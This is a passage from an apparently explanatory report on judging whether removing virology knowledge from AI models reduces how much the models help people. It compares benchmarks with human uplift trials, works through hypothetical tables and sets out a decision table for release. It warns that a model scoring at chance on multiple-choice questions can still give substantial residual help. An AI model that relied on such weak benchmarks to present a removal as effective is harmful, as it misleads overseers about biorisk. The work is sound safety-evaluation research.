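|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 70% | 80% | 45% |
| Large, with virology removed | 30% | 80% | 40% |

Across the three ordinary models, both tests predict people's success rate perfectly, and each 10-point increase in test score corresponds to a 5-percentage-point increase in success. For the model in the last row, the virology test predicts a success rate of 25% and the history test predicts 45%. The actual rate is 40%, so the history test gives the better forecast even though it has nothing to do with the task. Data from the ordinary models could not have revealed this, because both tests fit those models equally well.

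There is some evidence that differences between models shrink when people use them. *ChatBench* (2025) compared people alone, models alone and people using models on the same benchmark questions. Even when two models alone had very different scores, the scores of people using them could be much closer. Forecasts based on the separate results for people and models only partly predicted how accurately people with a model would answer each question. The forecasts had correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 with the actual results, so they explained about 30% to 40% of the variation. The study compared different models, not two versions of one, so the difference between a model before and after capability removal could shrink by more or less.

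Anthropic's results allow a similar comparison:

| Measurement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| First long virology task | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Critical failures by people using the model (lower is better) | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Judging by the two long tasks, the models seem almost equally useful, but people using Mythos Preview had about a third fewer critical failures than people using Opus 4.6. Only 10 people used Opus 4.6 and 12 used Mythos Preview, so chance may explain part of the difference. Opus 4.5 is harder to compare because its users had four days for the task instead of three.

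Even a high correlation may not make a benchmark precise enough for a decision. Suppose removal effects vary between pairs of models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a benchmark's gap correlates with them at 0.8. The typical error in its predictions is then 10 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 6 points, and about one prediction in 20 will be wrong by more than 12 points. Developers could use such a benchmark to help choose between removal methods, but not to decide whether an off version meets a margin of 5 points.

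The margin also applies to residual uplift, which is how much better people do with the off version than with search. The on-off gap doesn't measure residual uplift, so researchers would need to check separately whether the off version's own score predicts it.

### What 16 configurations could add

GRAM could reduce the number of participants needed to collect the human data. Each of its four modules is present in eight of the 16 configurations. Researchers could randomly assign 160 people to the configurations, ten to each, and give everyone tasks in all four subjects. For each subject, such as virology, they would compare the 80 people who have that module with the 80 who don't. Four separate trials of that size would need 640 people. Adding a search-only group would require more participants.

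The researchers would run every benchmark on all 16 configurations, which statisticians call a factorial design, and compare the gaps with the human results. This design is easiest to interpret if the modules don't affect one another, and Roland and colleagues found that GRAM predicted virology text about equally well whether the virology module was active alone or with the other three.

But if the modules are independent, the 16 configurations provide only four distinct data points for testing a benchmark, one for each subject. The eight pairs of configurations that differ only in virology all have the same virology gap, and the same is true of the other subjects. Each data point is also imprecise. If everyone did one task per subject and the success rates were 45% and 24%, the margin of error for each removal effect would be about 14 percentage points either way.

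The table shows how little a few points can establish when the correlation between benchmark gaps and human removal effects comes out at 0.6:

| Independent on-off pairs | Plausible range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Designers could get more data points by turning modules partly down, using several sizes of model or adding subject areas. Roland and colleagues trained small models with up to 20 modules on children's stories. Twenty modules would allow over a million configurations but cover only 20 subject areas. Partly turned-down versions of one module are closely related, so they add less information than new subject areas would.

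There are no data points yet, because nobody has published a removal trial. Trials of complete models can't supply them, because they used different people, tasks and baselines, and most gave participants several models at once. Even with two removal trials a year and one new pair in each, collecting ten pairs would take five years, and by then both the models and people's skill in using them would have changed.

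### When a benchmark falls to chance but the help remains

Suppose a developer removes virology knowledge from a model and tests both versions on 200 multiple-choice questions. The developer then repeats the test with a relevant passage in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. Finally, the developer asks people with a search engine to work out why experiments on a harmless virus failed.

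| Measurement | On version | Off version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without a passage | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
| Questions with a passage | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| People diagnosing experiments | 56% | 51% | 5 points |

People with search alone succeed 30% of the time. Total uplift is therefore 26 points, and removal eliminates only 5 of those points, or 19%. The residual uplift of 21 points would exceed every margin considered so far. Yet the developer could truthfully announce, based on the first row alone, that the model now does no better than guessing.

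In this example, most of the missing facts are on public web pages. People lack the ability to connect those facts to a cloudy flask or an empty plate, and the off version can still help with that after they paste in a page. The developer would have found this out with almost no extra work by running the test with a passage.

A benchmark can also understate the effect of a removal. If only 8 of the 200 questions need the removed knowledge, losing all of it lowers the score by at most 4 percentage points. People's success rate could still fall from 56% to 35% if those 8 questions covered the one fault for which search engines return poor explanations, and a developer who trusted the benchmark would then abandon a removal that worked.

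### Choosing between a correlate and a trial

A correlate can lead developers to release an unsafe off version, abandon a useful removal or pay for an unneeded trial. Releasing an unsafe version is usually much worse than the other two errors, so developers should require less evidence to reject an off version than to approve one.

| Evidence from correlates | What it justifies | Main error it risks |
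|---|---|---|
| The off version, working alone, beats search on the target tasks by more than the margin | Rejecting it without a trial | Rejecting a safe version because of leaked answers or a faulty task |
| Both versions score alike on every test, none of them near its floor or ceiling | Redoing the removal without a trial | Abandoning a removal that took away one crucial fact |
| The off version falls to chance on questions without documents | More tests, with documents and live search | Mistaking lost knowledge for lost help |
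| The off version stays weak with documents, search and good agent software | A restricted release of a hosted model, with a trial to follow | Months of unnoticed uplift |
| The same results, but the developer wants to publish the weights | A trial before publication | Delay and expense, if the trial only confirms the results |
| The correlates disagree | A trial on the tasks where they disagree | Missing a problem on the other tasks |

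Correlates are more trustworthy in cybersecurity than in laboratory biology. An agent that breaks into a practice network has already done much of what an attacker wants, whereas answering a virology question correctly involves none of the physical work of growing a virus. A developer that can afford only one human trial should normally use it to test laboratory biology.

A trial result isn't automatically more reliable than a correlate. Righetti thinks trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because participants can be slow to learn to use it and outsiders may take months to build good tools around it. This is another reason to hold the off version to the same margin when it works alone.

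The decision also depends on what the developer will do while waiting. If the on version is already in public use behind filters, holding back the off version until a trial is finished keeps the more capable model in use. Correlates showing that the off version is no more dangerous on any test would be enough to justify switching to it immediately, but not to justify turning off the filters.
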